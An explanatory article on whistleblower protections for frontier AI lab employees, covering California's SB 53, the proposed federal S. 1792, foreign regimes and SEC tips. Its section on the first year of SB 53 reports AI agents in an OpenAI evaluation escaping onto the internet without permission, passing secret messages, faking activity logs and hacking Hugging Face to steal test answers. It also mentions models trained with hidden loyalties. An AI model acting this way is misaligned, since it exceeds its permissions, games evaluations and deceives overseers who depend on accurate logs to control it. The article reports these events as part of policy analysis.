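The company then has to follow what it has written. Before SB 53, a lab that promised to log every use of its most capable model could ignore that promise without breaking any AI law. If a large frontier developer now puts the promise in its framework, an executive who gets unlogged access may cause the company to break state law, and any employee can report that.

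How much this helps depends on what the company commits to in its framework, because the act sets no minimum standard for those commitments. If a lab writes only that it "applies appropriate access controls", its employees have very little they can cite as a violation. Leaders planning a scheme could also loosen the framework in advance, although the company would have to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

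Large frontier developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are due every three months unless the company specifies another reasonable schedule. The office must give access only to officials who need to see them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's public records law.

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large frontier developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. This may be the most useful rule in the act for employees, since they can often tell when a public claim does not match what they see at work. The Institute for Law & AI notes that they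 can now safely report such claims for the first time, though only to the authorities or their own company.

### The anonymous internal channel

Every large frontier developer must give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously, inside the company, a danger from a catastrophic risk or a breach of the transparency rules. The Institute for Law & AI thinks other employees can most likely also use this process to report violations of law.

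Each month, the company must update the person who made the report on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. This duty does not extend to an officer or director whom the employee has accused of wrongdoing.

The exception for accused officers is valuable against an insider scheme, but it solves only part of the problem. An employee who has noticed a project with thousands of chips and no research group may not know who is behind it. If the employee accuses nobody, the report goes to all the officers and directors, including any who are running the scheme. If the employee does accuse an executive, the act removes the requirement to show that executive the report but does not expressly forbid the company from doing so. Any friends the executive has on the board still receive the report.

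Anonymity may also be hard to preserve when only four or five people could have seen a particular log. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause for that belief to sue over retaliation under section 1107.1. If the company works out who reported an honest but poorly supported suspicion, that person could therefore have no claim under that section.

Companies must tell covered employees about these rights. They can post a notice in every workplace and send an equivalent notice to new and remote staff, or give each covered employee a written notice every year and have them acknowledge it.

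### What an employee can win

A covered employee who suffers retaliation can sue. The employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the company's action. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a considerably higher standard, that it would have taken the same action for legitimate, independent reasons. If a lab dismissed a security engineer two weeks after a report and blamed poor performance, it would need strong evidence that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

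Before the trial, the court must also grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law. In deciding whether relief is just, it must consider whether other covered employees would be afraid to use their rights. The order stays in force while the company appeals. This could shorten the time an employee spends out of work waiting for a verdict, although the company can still discipline or dismiss the employee for unrelated conduct.

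An employee who wins can recover reasonable legal fees, but it is less certain what else they can recover. Luskin notes that section 1107.1 does not mention back pay or compensatory or punitive damages, and expects this to cause further litigation. The Institute for Law & AI says that a whistleblower who sues would be entitled to damages. The Institute is probably right, because the act's remedies add to those in other California laws, but employees might have to rely on those other laws to get damages. Luskin adds that SB 53 lets companies send such disputes to private arbitration. The act also does not mention vested equity, so an employee whose company cancelled it would have to argue that this was retaliation.

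The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation. That is less than 0.002% of a year's revenue for a large frontier developer, which has annual revenue of more than $500 million. The penalty for breaking the transparency rules is up to $1 million per violation, but only the Attorney General can sue for it, and only against large frontier developers. A company might therefore find it cheaper to dismiss a whistleblower than to admit that it had violated its framework. The threat of a lawsuit by the employee, in which the company bears the burden of proof, is probably a stronger deterrent than either fine.

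A protected report does not guarantee an investigation. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene if nobody has broken a law, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded. Every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns, but Ganz and Koch do not say how many people responded. They also report that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert.

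### What lawmakers cut

SB 53 replaced a more ambitious bill, Wiener's SB 1047, which would have protected contractors and advisers as well as employees. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their June 2025 report formed the basis of SB 53. Early drafts of SB 53 also protected contractors, but amendments replaced dozens of lines in early September 2025, shortly before the final votes.

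The analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the changes lawmakers made to the bill as it moved through the legislature. They removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Companies no longer had to publish their risk assessments of models used internally and could send confidential summaries to the state instead. Lawmakers also raised the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer from $100 million to $500 million and changed the definition of some kinds of critical safety incident to require actual harm.

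Several of these changes make insider schemes easier to hide. An outside auditor could have checked whether access logs were complete without relying on an employee to speak up. Contractors who test models might notice a hidden loyalty, and those with other clients depend less on the goodwill of the company's leaders.

It is unclear who asked for each change. Wiener told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall the details, and his office declined to name the people involved. His staff acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group that represents AI companies. Anthropic gave what Wiener's spokesperson called "technical assistance" and later publicly supported the bill.

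Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, defended the narrower version. He said that if the act protected too many people, more of them might use it unfairly against companies, which also worried about their trade secrets and about whistleblowers dragging them into disputes. Defending against weak claims does cost companies money. The argument about trade secrets is less convincing, because section 1107.1 protects reports only to the authorities or to people inside the company, and covered employees' reports to the state are exempt from public records requests. Letting contractors report in the same way would not have given competitors access to anything.

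Wiener called protecting reports about dangers that break no law a "very bold new step." This protection was new to California's general whistleblower law, but the San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways already protected such reports, and covered contractors too. California's health care law likewise protects reports of unsafe patient care.

### The first year

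SB 53 does not name the companies it applies to. On 26 January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI qualified as a large one. That list is almost certainly out of date. The 10^26 threshold counts the computing used for the original training run and for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Greenberg Traurig's *California expands whistleblower retaliation protections for employees in the AI sector* (2025) predicted that technical progress could bring many more models above it. Anthropic and Google have far more than $500 million in revenue, so each becomes a large frontier developer once it starts training a model above the threshold. But the act does not require companies to publish how much computing they used, so employees may be unsure whether it protects them.

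Outsiders also cannot easily find out how well the internal channels work. OpenAI had an anonymous integrity hotline before SB 53, and the act now requires large frontier developers to add monthly updates and quarterly reports to the board. It does not require them to publish how their channels operate or how many reports they receive. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

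The hearing concerned the first major incident to test the act. Between June and July, AI agents in an internal OpenAI evaluation exploited a software flaw to get onto the internet without permission. They left secret messages for one another, faked parts of their activity logs and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to the evaluation. About 700 agents joined the attack. OpenAI itself made the incident public. An official from the Office of Emergency Services said at the hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

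Faking logs looks very much like deceiving a developer to subvert its monitoring, which can be a critical safety incident. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially increased risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Under the state's interpretation, OpenAI would not have broken the reporting rule by keeping quiet about the hack. An employee who reported that silence to the Attorney General would have had to argue that it was reasonable to believe it was illegal.

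California Attorney General Rob Bonta has since opened a formal investigation of OpenAI, in August, and served a subpoena on the company at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued in mid-November. His office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit also calls the company a public nuisance. California could bring claims for deception and public nuisance long before SB 53, but the case shows that the office that receives whistleblowers' reports is willing to sue a leading lab.

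The hack also increased support for a stronger law. Mission Local reported that OpenAI's leaders, who had opposed SB 1047, were now calling for changes to SB 53. On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act. According to her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill would require developers to report incidents like the hack within 24 hours and to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections, although the office's summary does not explain how. An embedded evaluator could be especially useful against an insider scheme because they would have access to the company without depending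 on its executives for their job. AB 1 is only a proposal, and SB 53 lost much of its force between its early drafts and its final version.

From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual report on the disclosures that covered employees have made under SB 53. The report will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. It need not include reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, or anything that stays inside a company. Very few disclosures in the first report could mean that the labs had little to hide, that employees did not know whether they were covered, or that they did not trust the state to act.

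## What would the proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act add?

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees and contractors across the United States who report a serious danger from AI, even if nobody has broken a law. The danger could fall far below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also protect anyone who reports a security lapse that could let someone steal an advanced model. Senators introduced it in May 2025, and it will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

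### What an employee could report

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, numbered S. 1792, protects reports about "AI security vulnerabilities" and "AI violations".

Under the Act, an AI security vulnerability is any failure or lapse in security that could let a person, including a foreign entity, acquire "emerging artificial intelligence technology" by theft or other means. A system counts as emerging technology if its performance, complexity or autonomy at least matches the state of the art at the time. A lapse qualifies even if nobody has stolen anything, and the definition makes no exception for theft by insiders. A security engineer could therefore probably report that an executive could copy a new model's weights without leaving a log entry.

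An AI violation is either of the following:

1. A violation of federal law related to the development, deployment or use of AI, or committed in the course of it.
2. A "failure to appropriately respond" to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The first item is broad enough to include ordinary federal crimes committed with a model, such as securities fraud, but it does not include violations of state law. The federal bill would not protect an employee who reported that a lab had broken SB 53 unless the same conduct also broke federal law or left a serious danger unaddressed. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to extend the bill to state AI laws because California, New York, Colorado and Illinois have been moving faster than Congress.

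A company's failure to follow its own safety procedures would not count as an AI violation under the Act either. In *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, Luskin proposes including it, and gives OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4 Omni as an example of what employees could then have reported. California has partly done this by requiring large frontier developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

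### A "substantial and specific" danger

The phrase "substantial and specific danger" comes from the Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989, which covers federal employees. That act applies it to public health or safety, and S. 1792 adds national security.

Courts have interpreted the standard for more than three decades. In 2008 a federal appeals court said to consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how bad it would be. A danger that would arise only under speculative or improbable conditions does not qualify. The case concerned Teresa Chambers, whom the Interior Department fired as chief of the US Park Police after she told the Washington Post that too few officers were protecting parks and parkways. She won her job back in 2011. Catherine Coward, the Georgia nurse, had also warned about understaffing, but she lost because the understaffing broke no law.

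Sayidali, Ganz and Koch write in Tech Policy Press that courts have not required a catastrophe before an employee may speak up. This makes the federal standard much easier to meet than California's. The standard could still be hard for some AI employees to meet, because courts give less weight to harm that is unlikely or far off. If a model gives a novice working instructions for a dangerous pathogen, the danger is fairly easy to describe. An engineer would have a weaker claim if they suspected that someone had trained a secret loyalty into a model, and that the loyalty would matter only two model generations later.

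### The company's response

Under S. 1792, the danger involves an AI violation only if there is a failure to respond to it "appropriately," which the bill does not define. The 1989 act does not require such a failure.

Gitau and colleagues call this wording unprecedented in federal whistleblower law and want Congress to delete it. They argue that employees would have to show both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. This somewhat overstates the burden, because the bill protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting an AI violation, even if they are wrong. But a junior researcher may not know how the company has responded to a danger, and so may have little basis for judging whether the response was adequate.

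Read literally, the bill might also fail to protect the first employee who notices a danger and reports it, even to a manager. If nobody else knows about the danger, the company has not yet failed to respond to it. A court would probably try to avoid such an odd result, but an employee deciding whether to speak could not be sure of that.

### Who is covered, and who may receive a report

The bill covers current and former employees and independent contractors of almost any business, regardless of its revenue or how much computing power it uses. Staff would therefore not have to work out whether their model had crossed 10^26 operations, or whether their job made them a covered employee under SB 53.

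Under the bill, whistleblowers could report to the Attorney General, a regulator, a law enforcement agency, or any member or committee of Congress. Within the company, they could report to a supervisor or to anyone they reasonably believed had the authority to investigate or stop the misconduct. They would not have to report to the company first. The bill would also protect people who testify or otherwise help in an official investigation.

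Including Congress is useful because no federal agency has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A congressional committee can hold a hearing about a danger even if no agency has the power to act on it.

The bill does not include journalists or the general public among the recipients of protected disclosures. It also protects only "lawful" acts, so an employee who broke the law to obtain evidence could lose protection.

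### From the Department of Labor to a federal court

A worker who suffers retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor, which would follow the procedure Congress created in 2000 for airline whistleblowers. That procedure requires the department to notify everyone named in the complaint, including the employer. Each side would have to prove much the same things as under SB 53, and the employer would again need clear and convincing evidence.

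If the department has not made a final decision within 180 days, the worker can sue in federal district court, unless the worker caused the delay in bad faith. Either side can ask for a jury. The National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for the bill, says in *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* that this spares whistleblowers the long delays common in administrative cases. A fired worker could still be out of work for those six months, but the airline procedure allows the department to order reinstatement after an initial investigation, while the case continues. Gitau and colleagues would add court orders that protect the worker's position as soon as there is reasonable cause to suspect retaliation.

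The bill's deadlines are unclear. S. 1792 bars lawsuits more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after the worker knew or should have known the relevant facts, with an absolute limit of ten years. Gitau and colleagues interpret the deadline as the later of the first two dates, but the text does not specify this. The airline law also gives workers only 90 days to file with the department. If that deadline applies here, a worker who waited a year to complain might be unable to sue.

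A worker who wins would get:

- their job back, with the seniority they would have had;
- twice the back pay they were owed, with interest;
- compensatory damages, including legal and expert fees;
- any other remedy that the department or court considers appropriate.

The bill imposes no fine for retaliation and offers whistleblowers no reward. Gitau and colleagues propose fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide annual revenue per violation, because they consider state penalties far too small to deter such wealthy companies. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $100 million, compared with $10,000 under SB 53.

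### Why employees could not sign these rights away

The Institute for Law & AI says the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers helped persuade lawmakers that a new law was needed. Under S. 1792, no contract, policy or condition of employment could waive or alter the rights the bill gives employees. Otherwise, a lab could put a waiver in every employment contract, and most new employees would sign it long before they had anything to report.

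Unlike SB 53, the Act applies the same rule to agreements that require arbitration before a worker can seek relief. A private arbitrator decides these disputes, usually without a jury and out of public view. A lab that could require arbitration might keep secret both a worker's dismissal and the reason for it.

### New York, the United Kingdom and the European Union

Some lab employees already have protections of this kind because of where they work. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law, the state's general whistleblower law, covers employees there. The Employment Rights Act 1996, which Parliament amended in 1998 to protect whistleblowers, covers Google DeepMind's staff in London. Staff in EU offices, such as those in Dublin, are covered by national laws implementing the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive.

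| | Who is covered | Does it protect reports of dangers that break no law? | Can employees go public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 1792 (proposed) | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific and the company has not responded appropriately | No |
| New York | Current and former employees and contractors | Yes, if the danger is substantial and specific | No |
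| United Kingdom | Workers, including agency staff and some contractors | Yes, if the health or safety of any individual is in danger | Yes, under strict conditions |
| European Union | Employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and others | Generally no; it covers breaches of EU law in listed fields, including the AI Act | Yes, for example if official channels fail or the danger is imminent |

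New York's law is the closest to S. 1792, and its protection does not depend on how the company responded. But employees are generally expected to try to tell their employer before they go to the authorities. Exceptions include employees who reasonably believe a supervisor would destroy evidence or conceal the problem, which could help someone who suspects a lab's leaders. S. 1792 would let employees go straight to an official in every case. Tech Policy Press describes New York as the exception among the states, most of which protect only reports of lawbreaking.

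S. 1792 would not protect an American employee who went to a newspaper after the authorities ignored their report. The British and European rules on going public address this weakness. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting public disclosure, except of classified information, if official channels have failed or would be futile, or if the danger is serious and imminent. The EU's AI Office also has an official reporting channel specifically for AI, which the same analysis calls the world's first.

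### What the bill leaves out

Sayidali, Ganz and Koch support S. 1792 but identify three gaps in it and in the related proposals.

The first concerns people who have not yet reported anything. Under the bill, a company could not enforce an NDA against a whistleblower who had made a protected report, but it could still ask employees to sign one that appeared to forbid such reports. The three writers cite a March 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the investigative arm of Congress, which found that broad NDAs discourage reporting even when they are unenforceable, because employees do not know they are unenforceable. The writers recommend copying the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids companies from impeding reports. SB 53 has a similar ban, but only for covered employees.

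They also object that the bill protects only people a company pays. Labs often give outside researchers access to unreleased models for testing. An evaluator employed by another organisation may have no contract with the lab, and an academic volunteer may have no employer for the work. The lab can end their access if it dislikes what they find. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone with access to a non-public system under a written agreement.

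A narrow definition has caused trouble before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Department of Labor dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 complaints, many because the worker was employed by a private subsidiary. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010.

The remaining gap in S. 1792 is that it would provide double back pay without specifying whether back pay includes shares. According to self-reported data cited by Gitau and colleagues, the median pay of Anthropic's engineers is about $557,000 a year, with 44–57% of it in equity. For an engineer who earned that much, half of it in equity, and spent two years out of work, double back pay would be about $1.1 million if a court counted only the cash and $2.2 million if it also counted the equity. Gitau and colleagues think the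 existing wording probably does allow recovery of lost equity, but a California court has held that stock options are not wages, and judges may regard the value of a private company's shares as speculative.

The bill forbids discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". This might stop a lab from excluding a former employee from share sales for making a report. OpenAI once threatened in its papers to exclude someone who would not sign. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch would remove the uncertainty by adding a sentence that makes it unlawful to claw back equity in retaliation.

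Many people at frontier labs hold visas sponsored by their employer, so losing the job can also mean losing the right to stay in the country. Back pay awarded two years later would be little use to someone who had already had to leave. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such workers stay and work while their complaints are pending.

### The case against the bill

Employers have some reason to object to the bill's breadth. Its definition of AI includes any system that learns from data and improves its performance, apart from common products such as word processors. A bank's fraud detector or a shop's customer service bot could qualify. Workers at many businesses could therefore present an ordinary workplace dispute as a warning about AI, and the employer might then have to meet the demanding "clear and convincing" standard. Sunny Gandhi cited the risk of unfair use as a reason to keep SB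 53 narrow, and the federal bill, S. 1792, would cover far more people.

The requirements of a reasonable belief and a specific danger should screen out many weak claims, though perhaps only after the employer has paid legal fees. Congress could answer much of this objection by limiting the bill to companies that develop advanced models. That would reintroduce some of the uncertainty about who is covered, but it would still protect the people most likely to see an insider scheme.

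Trade secrets are the other concern. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* accepts that lawmakers must balance disclosure against companies' legitimate interest in secrecy. It considers S. 1792 better than SB 53 because it protects more people and more kinds of report while still respecting that interest. The bill's limited list of recipients supports this view, since it excludes competitors and the press. Trade secrets are less certain to stay confidential when reported to Congress, because a member could speak publicly about what an employee had disclosed.

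### The bill's path through Congress

Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced S. 1792 on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Coons explained his support by saying that tech companies know far more about their products' risks than regulators, independent researchers or the public do (Office of Sen. Coons, 2025). The House has a companion bill, H.R. 3460.

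The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. That June, 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, to support it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Sen. Chuck Grassley's office. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the bill as still in committee in July 2026, and there is no sign that it has moved since.

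The bill's sponsors have also tried a faster route, the annual National Defense Authorization Act. Members of Congress try to attach other measures to it because it almost always becomes law. On 24 June 2026 Grassley and Coons submitted amendment 6115 to the Senate's version, S. 4784, with protections that Tech Policy Press describes as nearly identical to those in S. 1792. The Congressional Record (2026) notes that the Senate ordered the amendment "to lie on the table", which means that senators could consider it later, not that they had rejected it. The same day's list includes more than 200 other amendments to the defence bill, so filing one is little indication that it will pass.

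By mid-October the House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate's had cleared only the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page lists no text agreed by the two chambers, though it may be out of date. Negotiators can still add an amendment that never received a vote, so the final defence bill is the best remaining chance for these protections this year. If negotiators leave the protections out and Congress does not pass S. 1792 separately, the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill in 2027 and start over in committee.

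### The Great American AI Act and state law

The third proposal, the Great American AI Act, is at an earlier stage. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a discussion draft to collect comments before introducing a bill. It too would have to start again in the new Congress.

Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with state laws. The draft would forbid AI companies to retaliate against employees who lawfully report violations of federal AI laws. This protection is much narrower than that in S. 1792, because it doesn't cover reports of dangers that break no law. The draft also lacks SB 53's requirements that companies tell covered employees about their rights and give them an anonymous internal channel. It would, however, require the independent audits that California's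 lawmakers removed from SB 53. Licensed auditors would examine large frontier developers every six months, with access to unredacted documents, and could find problems that no employee had reported.

In return, the draft would override some state laws for three years. States could not keep or enforce a law that "specifically regulates" the development of an AI model. They could still regulate how companies offer and use AI after deployment, and enforce generally applicable laws. The Future of Privacy Forum expects the greatest effect on frontier AI laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

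California's general whistleblower law, Section 1102.5, would almost certainly survive because it applies to every industry. SB 53's rules on safety frameworks and incident reports probably would not, but the draft contains similar federal duties, so an employee who found that a lab had ignored its framework could still report a violation of law.

It is harder to predict what would happen to section 1107.1, SB 53's whistleblower section. A court could decide that it regulates how companies treat their staff, not how they develop models. But the section applies only to frontier developers, is part of an act about frontier models and uses that act's definition of catastrophic risk, so a court could also decide that it loses force with the rest of the act. In that case, covered employees in California would lose their protection for reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, and the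 draft would not replace it.

S. 1792 would fill that gap if Congress passed both measures. It has no clause overriding state law, so by itself it would add to the protections California employees already have. A coalition of whistleblower groups asked Congress in December 2025 to pass S. 1792 and to reject federal preemption of state AI laws.

Preemption could also return in another bill. Congress has been considering it since at least 2025, when the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In September 2026, senators were negotiating a bill that would require AI companies to show they were taking reasonable precautions against harm (Rozen, 2026, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*). The draft would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan,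 2026).

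## When can a lab employee go to the SEC?

An employee of any frontier developer, public or private, can report a possible violation of securities law to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The employee can stay anonymous by reporting through a lawyer, and may receive 10–30% of the money the SEC collects. But the report must concern deception of investors or misconduct in the markets, so a dangerous model is not enough on its own. An employee of a private company such as OpenAI who tells only a manager has no protection under federal securities law until they also tell the SEC.

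### What the SEC polices

Shares in a private company are securities, and the share-like units that labs give their staff almost certainly are too. The ban on securities fraud therefore applies when a private lab raises money or arranges a share sale for its employees, even though its stock isn't traded on an exchange.

A lab might break securities law by telling investors something false that would matter to their decision to buy. An employee might commit insider trading by trading on important non-public information in breach of a duty to the company, and a trader might break the law by manipulating a price. Public companies have further duties, such as filing accurate accounts and keeping proper financial controls.

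The employee does not have to prove any of this. Under the SEC's rules, which the law firm Cooley reprints, a person becomes a whistleblower by giving the SEC written information about a "possible violation" of the securities laws.

### Filing a tip

The employee fills in Form TCR (tip, complaint or referral) online or on paper. The SEC's *Information About Submitting a Whistleblower Tip* warns that an employee who has told a newspaper or another agency must also send the information to the SEC promptly to qualify for an award.

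An employee who wants to stay anonymous and still qualify for an award needs a lawyer. The employee signs the tip form under penalty of perjury and gives it to the lawyer, who checks the employee's identity, keeps the signed form and files the tip. SEC staff can then send questions to the lawyer. The employee doesn't have to give the SEC their name until it is about to pay an award. The SEC must generally keep the name confidential, but may have to reveal it if a case goes to court.

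The SEC does not have to investigate a tip. It received about 27,000 tips in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), although two people sent about 12,000 of them. More than half concerned market manipulation or fraud in selling investments. A tip about a lab's undisclosed use of its own model would be unusual, and the employee or their lawyer would have to explain why it was a matter for the SEC.

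### When the SEC pays

The SEC pays an award if someone volunteers original information that leads to a successful enforcement action with monetary sanctions of more than $1 million. Sanctions include penalties and illegal profits that the wrongdoer must give up. Information is original if it comes from the person's own knowledge or analysis and the SEC did not already have it. An engineer who worked out from usage logs what an executive was doing could therefore qualify without having seen any trades.

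In the earlier example, an executive has an unreleased model trade through a friend's investment fund. Suppose the trading was illegal and made $30 million, and a court orders the pair to repay the profit and pay a $10 million penalty.

- If the SEC collects the full $40 million, the employee who reported them receives between $4 million and $12 million.
- If it collects only $10 million, the largest possible award is $3 million. The rules presume the full 30% when the SEC expects the largest possible award to be no more than $5 million, so the employee would probably receive that amount.
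- If it collects nothing, the employee receives nothing. In 2025 the SEC approved an award to a whistleblower who had saved its staff considerable time, but made no payment because it had not collected any money.

Where the presumption does not apply, the SEC sets the percentage based on how significant the information was and how much the whistleblower helped. It may pay more to someone who also used the company's internal reporting system, and less to someone who took part in the wrongdoing or waited unreasonably long to report it. In 2025 it reduced four awards for participation and eight for delay. An engineer who helped insert hidden training data could still win an award if the scheme broke securities law, but the award would not protect the engineer from prosecution.

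The penalty for delay is awkward for lab employees, who may have noticed only one odd thing. If they file early with little evidence, the SEC may ignore the tip, but if they wait for more, they may receive a smaller award.

People whose job is to find wrongdoing, such as compliance staff and internal auditors, usually cannot claim an award for what they learn at work until 120 days after they report it inside the company. Exceptions include cases where they reasonably believe the company is obstructing an investigation.

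### Smaller awards since 2023

Award payments have fallen sharply, with a partial recovery in 2026. The totals up to 2025 come from *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size* (Wang, 2026), and the latest total comes from *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (Smoak, 2026). The averages are calculated from those figures.

| Fiscal year (to 30 September) | Total awarded | People | Average |
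|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

The payments behind these averages are very uneven. One person received $279 million in 2023, nearly half of that year's total. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of the 2026 fiscal year. By 10 August the SEC had awarded $88 million, but Wang found that nearly 90% of that had gone to three people and that 14 others had received less than $500,000 each. Those smaller awards are well below the $1.7 million in equity that Kokotajlo expected to lose.

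The SEC denies most claims for whistleblower awards. In 2025 it granted awards to 48 people and denied them to 275. Many of the denied claimants had sent information that investigators never used, so these figures are a poor guide to the chances of an employee with direct evidence.

Congress fixed the 10–30% range, so the SEC cannot offer a successful whistleblower less than 10%. It has discretion over the percentage within that range and over whether a claimant meets the conditions. Smoak, writing for a law firm that represents whistleblowers, thinks the agency has become "more stingy" but still strongly supports the programme. Stephen Kohn, chairman of the National Whistleblower Center, told Wang that small awards and "overly technical denials" were self-defeating because large awards bring senior executives forward. Lawyers who represent whistleblowers have an interest in larger awards,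 but Kohn's point matters for insider schemes. A senior executive at a lab may have tens of millions of dollars in equity, and an award of a few hundred thousand would replace little of it.

The agency's enforcement work has changed too. According to the employment law firm Outten & Golden's *Whistleblower Blog*, the SEC has fewer enforcement staff and has consolidated field offices and disbanded some units to concentrate on traditional harm to investors, such as insider trading, market manipulation and offering fraud. The SEC (2026) reported 348 enforcement actions in the 2026 fiscal year and orders for $1.095 billion. Two-thirds of its standalone cases charged at least one individual. A case against an executive who trades illegally for personal gain fits these priorities well, but one against a lab that exaggerates its safety procedures to investors fits less well unless investors stand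 to lose a great deal of money.

### Rule 21F-17

An award is little use to an employee whose contract forbids them to contact the SEC. Under Rule 21F-17, no person "may take any action to impede" someone from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). That includes enforcing, or threatening to enforce, a confidentiality agreement to stop such a communication. The main exception protects lawyers' confidential dealings with their clients.

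The words "no person" make the rule broader than many securities laws, since they cover private companies and individual managers. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a privately held energy company, $225,000 because its separation agreements let departing employees contact the SEC but made them give up any award for doing so. The same year the SEC fined the investment firm D.E. Shaw $10 million for forbidding employees to disclose confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for SEC whistleblowers. Legal Dive, which describes both cases, notes that the wording of an agreement can break the rule even if the company never acts against anyone.

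Another case looks much more like the cover-up of an insider scheme. An employee of NS8, a private fraud-detection company, had complained that the company was inflating its customer numbers. Cooley PubCo (2022) summarizes the SEC's account. David Hansen, an NS8 executive, limited the employee to read-only access to a company system "so it looks like an error". He used an administrator's account to get into the employee's computer, then left the computer and its password in the chief executive's office. Someone accessed the employee's social media and other accounts, and the chief executive fired the employee. The SEC found that Hansen had broken Rule 21F-17. Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented because she did not think the SEC had explained how Hansen's actions hindered the employee from contacting it.

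As her objection shows, the rule protects an employee's communication with the SEC but not the employee's job. It also leaves enforcement to the SEC, so an employee whom a company has silenced or fired needs another law to recover lost pay.

### Two laws against retaliation

Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform act that created the award programme, also forbids retaliation against whistleblowers. For several years courts disagreed about whether it protected people who reported only to their employer. The Supreme Court settled the question in *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018). Paul Somers, a vice-president at a company that owns data centres, had told senior managers about suspected securities violations, and the company fired him before he told the SEC. The court ruled unanimously that the act did not protect him, because it defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC.

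The Sarbanes-Oxley Act would protect an employee who made a report like Somers's to managers, but mainly at public companies.

| | Dodd-Frank | Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Which employers? | Public and private | Public companies, subsidiaries included in their accounts, and some contractors |
| Who must receive the report? | The SEC, in writing, before the retaliation | A federal agency, Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or to investigate |
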